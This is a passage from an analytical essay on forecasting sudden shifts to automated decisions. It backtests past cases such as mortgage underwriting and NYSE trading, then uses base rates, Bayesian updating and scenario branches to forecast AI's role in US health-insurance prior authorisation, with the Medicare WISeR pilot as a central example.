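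Big customers wanted the change too. The Investment Company Institute, the trade association for American investment funds, called the plan an important step in "much needed automation" and asked for more (*Institute Calls for Increased Automation at NYSE*, 2004). In January 2005, an official at the exchange wrote to the SEC that the agency's rewrite of the national trading rules was "close to bearing fruit" (Yeager, 2005). The SEC adopted the new rules, Regulation NMS, that June.

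The timing was harder to predict than the direction. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2005) shows that the exchange was still amending its plan in June 2005. The SEC approved the plan on 22 March 2006, after three more amendments, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006). The first stocks switched in October, more than a year after the SEC adopted the regulation.

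The size of the change was even harder to foresee. Thain presented the new market as giving customers more choice in how to trade NYSE shares. His description gave little hint that most of the trading would go elsewhere within about three years.

### Document review in 2011

At the end of 2011, the signs for predictive coding looked at least as good as they had for mortgage software. Grossman and Cormack had just published their evidence that software-assisted teams could outperform human reviewers, and the *Da Silva Moore* case was already before Peck.

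Use was also growing. eDiscovery Daily, a software vendor's blog, reported a survey in which 15% of attorneys had used predictive coding in 2011 and 23% in 2012. This seems to be the closest thing to a measurement of use before and after Peck's ruling. The log-odds rose by about 0.5, a normal rate for an S-curve, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The survey also counted anyone who had tried the software once. In 2012, nearly 44% of attorneys in large firms had used it, compared with 5% of solo attorneys.

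After the ruling, surveys repeatedly suggested that the use of predictive coding would soon surge. Network Computing's *Annual e-Discovery Demands, Expenses Skyrocket* reported that 81% of in-house lawyers in one survey, mostly at Fortune 1000 companies, knew about it. In another survey, covered by CCB Journal, 90% of participants named document review as their biggest cost problem. FTI Technology, which sells electronic discovery services, found that 55% of respondents were considering predictive coding, and a year later that 57% expected it to be a key tactic in 2015. But even in 2021, only a minority of specialists used it routinely, and ComplexDiscovery noted that many people in the industry had openly questioned whether it was catching on.

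The mortgage lenders in Mortech 96 had budgeted for the software or planned to install it, while the lawyers were considering it or expected it to matter to the industry. Having an opinion about a technology requires no commitment, so it is weak evidence that someone will buy it.

Some signs at the time also pointed against a jump. No gatekeeper could make law firms switch. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) called for industry benchmarks and standards, which implies that adequate ones didn't exist yet. Barkett (2012), in *More on the Ethics of E-Discovery*, introduced lawyers to the ethics of predictive coding under the heading "An Increasingly Realistic Hypothetical". So the profession was still working out the terms for using it. The jump that other signs suggested for document review didn't come, though use rose over the following decade.

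### Courts in 2019 and the EU platform in 2015

Little in 2019 suggested that court hearings were about to move online. The pilots in Utah and Collin County tested negotiation platforms, not hearings, and most courts moved their hearings online only when Covid-19 closed the buildings.

Before the pandemic, a forecaster could have listed the institutions that needed people in the same room, and courts would have been near the top. The list would have shown which institutions were vulnerable to a pandemic, but not when one would come. Judges still decided the cases, so someone forecasting only automated *decisions* would have been right to expect no jump.

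The European Union's complaints platform was the reverse case, with a clear date and almost no effect. EU lawmakers passed the regulation creating it in 2013, and most of the regulation applied from January 2016. Anyone who only counted upcoming rules in 2015 would have expected a large change, but the regulation let online traders ignore complaints, and most did.

Regulation NMS also came with a start date, but a market that kept executing trades by hand lost protection for its prices. So a forecaster who knows a rule is coming still has to read who must do what, and what happens to those who don't.

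### Counting hits and false alarms

In the table, a *hit* means the sign was present before a sharp rise, a *miss* means a sharp rise happened without the sign, and a *false alarm* means the sign was present but no sharp rise followed. A dash means the evidence is unclear, and the totals exclude those cases.

| Sign | Mortgages 1997 (rise) | Trading 2005 (rise) | Courts 2019 (rise) | Document review 2011 (no jump) | EU platform 2015 (no jump) | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
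|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation clearly cheaper | No | – | – | Yes | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backlog | No | – | – | Yes | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bought but little used | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gatekeeper's pilot or standard | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule with a start date | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Case on a court's calendar | No | No | No | Yes | No | 0 | 3 | 1 |
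| Shared data and formats | No | Yes | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepted by insurers or professional bodies | Yes | Yes | – | No | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Acceptance by insurers and professional bodies came before the jump in every case, but there are only three cases. Mortgage insurers also accepted statistical scoring several years before most lenders did, so anyone relying on that sign would have expected the change too soon.

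The gatekeeper sign has the next best record, but one of the judgements behind it could easily go the other way. I don't count the European Commission as a gatekeeper, because the 2013 regulation made clear that it had no power to make traders take part. If we count it as one because it built and announced the platform, the sign has one more false alarm.

A forecaster who had waited for both a gatekeeper's move and a system that institutions had bought but hardly used would have predicted the changes in mortgages and trading, missed the one in courts and raised no false alarms. But with eight signs and only five cases, some combination was almost bound to do well by chance.

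### Slowing down near a tipping point

Researchers who study lakes, forests and the climate look for a different kind of warning in the system's fluctuations. Near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The effects of each disturbance then overlap more with those of the next, so the fluctuations get larger and each measurement is more like the one before it.

The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive process. Let y(t) be the distance at time t between the share of decisions that go through software and its usual level. Then

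y(t+1) = φ·y(t) + e(t+1),

where φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one period later and e is a random shock with standard deviation s. If φ is below 1, the variance of y settles at s²/(1 − φ²), because each period the old variance shrinks by a factor of φ² and the shocks add s². The correlation between one value and the next, called the *autocorrelation*, is φ. As φ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

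In the adoption model described earlier, φ is b·g, the number of further adoptions that each adoption causes. With b = 40, adoption jumps when the cost falls below about 66.3. The table shows what happens as the cost approaches that level, with random shocks of one percentage point.

| Cost | Usual adoption | φ | Disturbance left after three rounds | Typical size of fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
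| 70 | 3% | 0.27 | 2% | 1.0 point |
| 67 | 9% | 0.65 | 28% | 1.3 points |
| 66.4 | 14% | 0.89 | 71% | 2.2 points |

At a cost of 66.4, a run of shocks that happened to raise adoption to about 20% would set off the jump before the cost reached the tipping point.

*From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well such signals have worked. In one whole-lake experiment, researchers altered the food web, and the signals appeared more than a year before the lake finished changing. In another, researchers stopped adding nutrients when the signals crossed a preset level, and a developing algal bloom reversed. But across five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, different signals often conflicted, though some appeared years ahead.

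Some evidence also comes from human behaviour. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) examined students' scores in maths practice. About 78% of the students who showed early signals later had a major change in performance. However, the signals didn't show whether performance would improve or worsen, and a noisier environment can produce the same pattern with no tipping point nearby.

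In other cases the signals have been little use. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that the signals gave no practical warning that honey bee colonies were about to collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, showed mathematically that stable parts of a complicated system can hide the signals until just before the change. They conclude that a lack of signals doesn't rule out an approaching change. For example, someone who tracked how many banks own a scoring program might see nothing unusual while staff gradually stopped questioning its scores.

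### Why adoption surveys can't show it

Institutions rarely give up a system they have adopted, so the share with one doesn't fluctuate around a usual level. How much they use it does fluctuate, because a lender can run more loans through its software one month and fewer the next. But most surveys of automation are annual and only a few years old.

If the true autocorrelation rose from 0.27 to 0.65 between one decade and the next, we couldn't tell the rise from chance using ten annual figures for each decade. The standard error of each estimate is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), where φ is the autocorrelation and n is the number of figures, or about 0.30 for the first decade and 0.24 for the second. The standard error of the difference is then 0.39, about as large as the rise. With 100 monthly figures in each period it would be 0.12, and the rise would stand out, but collecting them would take more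 than sixteen years. eDiscovery Today's survey, one of the longer series on document review, has run once a year since 2021.

Sampling error makes this worse. Even if the respondents to the 2026 edition were a random sample, the standard error would be about 2 points. With that much error in every survey, the measured autocorrelation in the adoption example would rise only from 0.06 to 0.49 as the cost fell from 70 to 66.4, while the true value rose from 0.27 to 0.89. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) describes a similar problem with epidemics, where doctors can't always be sure who has the disease.

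An ordinary S-curve can also mislead. Autocorrelation is high while use climbs steadily, even without a tipping point, because each year's figure is close to the previous one. Analysts can subtract the trend first, but with ten figures they would mostly be guessing at its shape.

### Jumps from outside

The signals come from a system gradually losing its stability, but a sudden push from outside can move a stable system too. In the adoption example, fluctuations are small and fade quickly at a cost of 70. If a ruling then cut the cost to 60 overnight, adoption would go from 3% to 97% in four rounds, with no sign of it in the earlier figures. Krueger and colleagues list shocks among the recognised causes of tipping, separately from gradual loss of stability.

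Cascades may also come without warning when institutions are very alike. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a growing load, where each fibre that breaks passes its share to the others. If the fibres vary moderately in strength, increasingly large bursts of breaks give some warning before the bundle fails, but if they are nearly identical, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle. Granovetter's threshold model has the same structure, so a group of similar banks that all buy from the same vendor could switch to automated decisions together, with hardly any early adopters beforehand.

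The three sharp rises in the backtest each followed an outside change: a fall in interest rates, a new trading rule and a virus. The Bund futures market would be the best place to look for slowing down because its monthly trading shares are available, but its jump also followed an outside change, the Frankfurt exchange's fee cut.

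## How would a forecast of the next jump be made?

American health insurers often make doctors get approval before giving a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. Software can do a growing part of the work of checking each request against the plan's rules and the patient's records. As far as anyone can tell, insurers haven't yet handed most of these decisions to software, so a forecast made in December 2026 can't benefit from hindsight the way the five-case backtest did.

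### How much insurers use software now

The best figures come from a survey that sixteen states sent to large health insurers in October 2024. DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues report in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* that 84% of the 93 companies that answered were using AI somewhere in their business. But Humphreys (2025) shows in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that prior authorisation came last of ten areas, with 29% in production compared with 70% for fraud detection.

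Of the 76 companies that sold insurance to individuals, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve requests, but only 9 to refuse them. These counts include both companies that had bought a system and companies that were only exploring one. They also don't measure how much each company used AI, and they are nearly two years old.

No official source seems to publish the share of requests that insurers decide without a clinician. The closest figure comes from a trial by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which said it could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. That is one company's account of two procedures, but it suggests the share could rise quickly once a system is in place.

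### Medicare's pilot

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Private companies run its Medicare Advantage plans, which often require approval before they cover care. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, rarely required approval until 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, started a pilot of the requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

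The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), targets 41 types of service and should run until the end of 2031. A technology company reviews the requests in each state. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) sets out the main rules:

- Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal.
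- The company earns a share of the money that Medicare saves.
- A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.
- A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

Traditional Medicare had rarely checked these services in advance, so WISeR mostly added a new decision rather than replacing one that people already made.

Doctors reacted almost at once. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) describes a comparison of the pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states got steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than trends elsewhere predicted, and the other targeted services nearly 20% less often. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026)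 reports no significant change in services that CMS had planned to include but never did, so it is unlikely that some unrelated difference between the states caused the drop.

But the gap narrowed in the second three months. The study also can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of having to ask, and paper forms might have done the same.

The launch went badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. Hospitals in Washington State said approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

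The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to get the programme's records. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and refusals. The letters don't show how individual patients fared.

WISeR's legal position is also shaky. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that CMS should have sent the plan to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal.

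### Limits on refusals

States have begun to restrict how insurers use AI. Under California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, only licensed clinicians may refuse coverage on medical grounds. Carroll (2025), in slides for a group of state insurance legislators, summarises the law as barring AI tools from replacing a provider's individual decisions.

Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that insurers also face class actions over refusals in which AI played a part. Refusals are risky even without AI. In a study that Carroll cites, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. So about a tenth of all refusals were overturned, and some of the refusals that nobody appealed were probably wrong too.

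### An event that anyone can check

"AI takes over prior authorisation" is a poor thing to forecast, because people could argue indefinitely about whether it had happened. A better version names the population, the level, the date and the source of the figure:

*In 2029, American health insurers, including Medicare Advantage plans, decide at least half of all prior authorisation requests without a clinician reading them. The figure must come from CMS, from state insurance commissioners, or from a survey of insurers that together cover at least half of privately insured Americans. If no such figure appears by the end of 2030, the question is void.*

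The three-year horizon matches the backtest. The event could happen without any change to the rules on refusals. If insurers approve 90 of every 100 requests, and the software's confidence score is high enough to approve 60 of those without review, it decides 60% of requests while clinicians still handle every refusal. The first mortgage systems worked similarly.

There is a real chance that nobody will publish the figure, so it would help to ask an easier question too, such as whether the commissioners' next survey will show prior authorisation at 50% or more in production, up from 29%. That would measure only adoption, but the answer would come from an existing source.

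### A starting rate

A forecaster should estimate how often such jumps happen before looking at prior authorisation. One way to do this is to split the history of each earlier case into three-year periods and count how many contain a sharp rise.

| Field | Years | Three-year periods | Periods with a sharp rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage underwriting | 1995–2003 | 3 | 1 |
| Small-business credit scoring | 1992–1997 | 2 | 1 |
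| Document review | 2012–2026 | 5 | 0 |
| Trading in NYSE-listed shares | 1991–2008 | 6 | 1 |
| Online dispute resolution in courts | 2017–2025 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 19 | 3 |

That gives 3 in 19, or 16%. The courts' sudden move to remote hearings doesn't count here, because judges still decided the cases.

The rate depends heavily on which histories go into the table. Adding telephone switchboards would add about twenty periods between 1920 and 1979 with no sharp rise, cutting the rate from 16% to 8% (3 in 39). The backtest had sharp rises in three of five cases, or 60%, but that is far too high because those dates were interesting partly for what came next. Software may also spread faster now than it did in the 1990s, as VantageScore did among mortgage lenders, which would justify a rate above 16%.

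### Updating on a sign

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a sign should change a forecast. In its odds form,

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if a jump is coming ÷ chance of the sign if not).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a sign is as common in quiet times as before a jump, the ratio is 1 and the forecast shouldn't change.

The sign to use here is a gatekeeper's pilot, since WISeR is one. In the backtest, such a pilot came before two of the three sharp rises and appeared in neither of the two quiet cases. Dividing 2/3 by zero gives an infinite ratio and a forecast of 100%, which five cases can't justify. A standard correction adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the sign and one without. The rates become 3 in 5 and 1 in 4, and the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4.

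The starting odds are 3 to 16, or 0.19. Multiplying by 2.4 gives 0.45, and 0.45 ÷ 1.45 is a probability of 31%.

Multiplying in the other seven signs as well would be a mistake, because WISeR is also a rule with a start date and would be counted twice.

CMS may not be much of a gatekeeper for private insurers, though, because they don't have to follow what it does in traditional Medicare, and WISeR borrowed its methods from them. National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that vendors could present the pilot as the "new, federally accepted standard", which is possible but hasn't clearly happened. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that the services WISeR covers are a small share of spending in their part of Medicare.

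CMS therefore controls private insurers about as loosely as the European Commission controlled online traders. The ratio falls to 1.2 if the Commission's platform counts as a gatekeeper's pilot, and rises to 3.75 if the courts count as a quiet case instead.

| Starting rate | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 2.4 | Ratio 3.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 39 (8%) | 9% | 17% | 24% |
| 3 in 19 (16%) | 18% | 31% | 41% |
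| 3 in 5 (60%) | 64% | 78% | 85% |

Across the full table, the starting rate affects the forecast most, moving it from 17% to 78% in the middle column. The bottom row is hard to defend, though, for the reason given above. Without it, the range is 9% to 41%, and how one reads the gatekeeper sign matters at least as much as the starting rate.

### Scheduled events as branches

The 31% assumes that WISeR continues, but Congress could soon end it. A temporary spending law keeps the programme running until 11 December 2026. In June a House committee approved a bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or similar programmes in traditional Medicare, but it stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the pilot. The president could veto a separate repeal, but a spending bill that the whole government depends on would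 be harder to veto.

CMS has said it may also add companies, regions and services to WISeR. Its first three-year agreements with companies expire at the end of 2028.

The probabilities below are judgements, except that the 16% and 31% come from the calculation above. Each group of branches covers one question.

| Question | Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of the event in that branch |
|---|---|---|---|
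| What happens to WISeR by the end of 2027? | Congress ends it | 40% | 16% |
| | It continues much as now | 40% | 31% |
| | CMS expands it | 20% | 45% |
| Does an insurer lose a major case over AI refusals by the end of 2028? | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| | No | 80% | 30% |
| Do most insurers come under a rule that a clinician must approve requests as well as refuse them? | Yes | 5% | 2% |
| | No | 95% | 29% |

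Within each group, the chance of the event must average about 28%, because otherwise the forecaster would hold two different forecasts of the same event. The current forecast is therefore 28%, and the table shows where it should move as each question is settled.

A court defeat for insurers is forecast to have only a modest effect, because they mostly want AI for approvals. It might even lead them to keep software out of refusals and use it more for easy requests. A win could also matter if some insurers are holding back until the law is clear.

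Other changes with known dates also favour automation. Since 1 January 2026 most publicly funded plans have had to meet deadlines for their decisions, and private insurers have promised to standardise electronic requests by 2027, according to Undark (2026). Tight deadlines make fast software more attractive, and common formats make it easier to install.

### Why cheaper AI might not bring the date forward

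The price of AI is only part of the cost of an automated decision. Suppose an insurer spends a total of $500 to review 100 requests by hand. The table gives invented costs for automating those reviews, with clinicians still reviewing the refusals.

| Cost per 100 requests | Today | Software 90% cheaper | Legal risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $100 | $10 | $100 |
| Clinicians' review of refusals | $200 | $200 | $200 |
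| Expected cost of lawsuits and appeals | $300 | $300 | $150 |
| Total | $600 | $510 | $450 |

Cutting the price of the software by 90% leaves automation more expensive than staff, and even free software would only match the cost of staff. Halving the legal risk makes automation cheaper than staff straight away. An insurer in this position would keep its staff through years of falling AI prices and then switch to automation after a favourable ruling, which would look like a sudden change of mind.

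Better AI, however, could lower both of the larger costs without any change in the law. A model that makes fewer wrong refusals would reduce lawsuits, and one that prepares a clear summary of each case would save the clinician time.

But if a clinician needs only a few seconds to sign a refusal drafted by software, the software has largely decided the outcome, and the event defined above would not include such cases. A forecaster should therefore also track how often clinicians overrule the software. CMS plans to have the WISeR companies report how often they reverse a refusal after a second look. Those reports would help a little, although they would leave out refusals that nobody resubmits.

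WISeR's payment rule complicates the forecast because the companies earn money when Medicare refuses to pay, and refusals need a clinician. Software that approves requests more cheaply lowers the companies' costs but doesn't add to their income.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 28% scores 0.52 if the event happens and 0.08 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

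Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest estimate. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². Its slope with respect to f is 2(f − p), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p.

The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who had used the uncorrected backtest counts and said 100% would get an infinitely bad score if the event didn't occur.

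One outcome can't show whether the method works. If 28% is right, its Brier score will be better on average by only 0.014 than that of a forecaster who ignores WISeR and says 16%. On a single question, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.11. It would take more than 200 similar questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error.

That is a good reason to score the branches too. The forecaster has already given a 60% probability that WISeR will still be running at the end of 2027, and that forecast can be scored two years before the main event.
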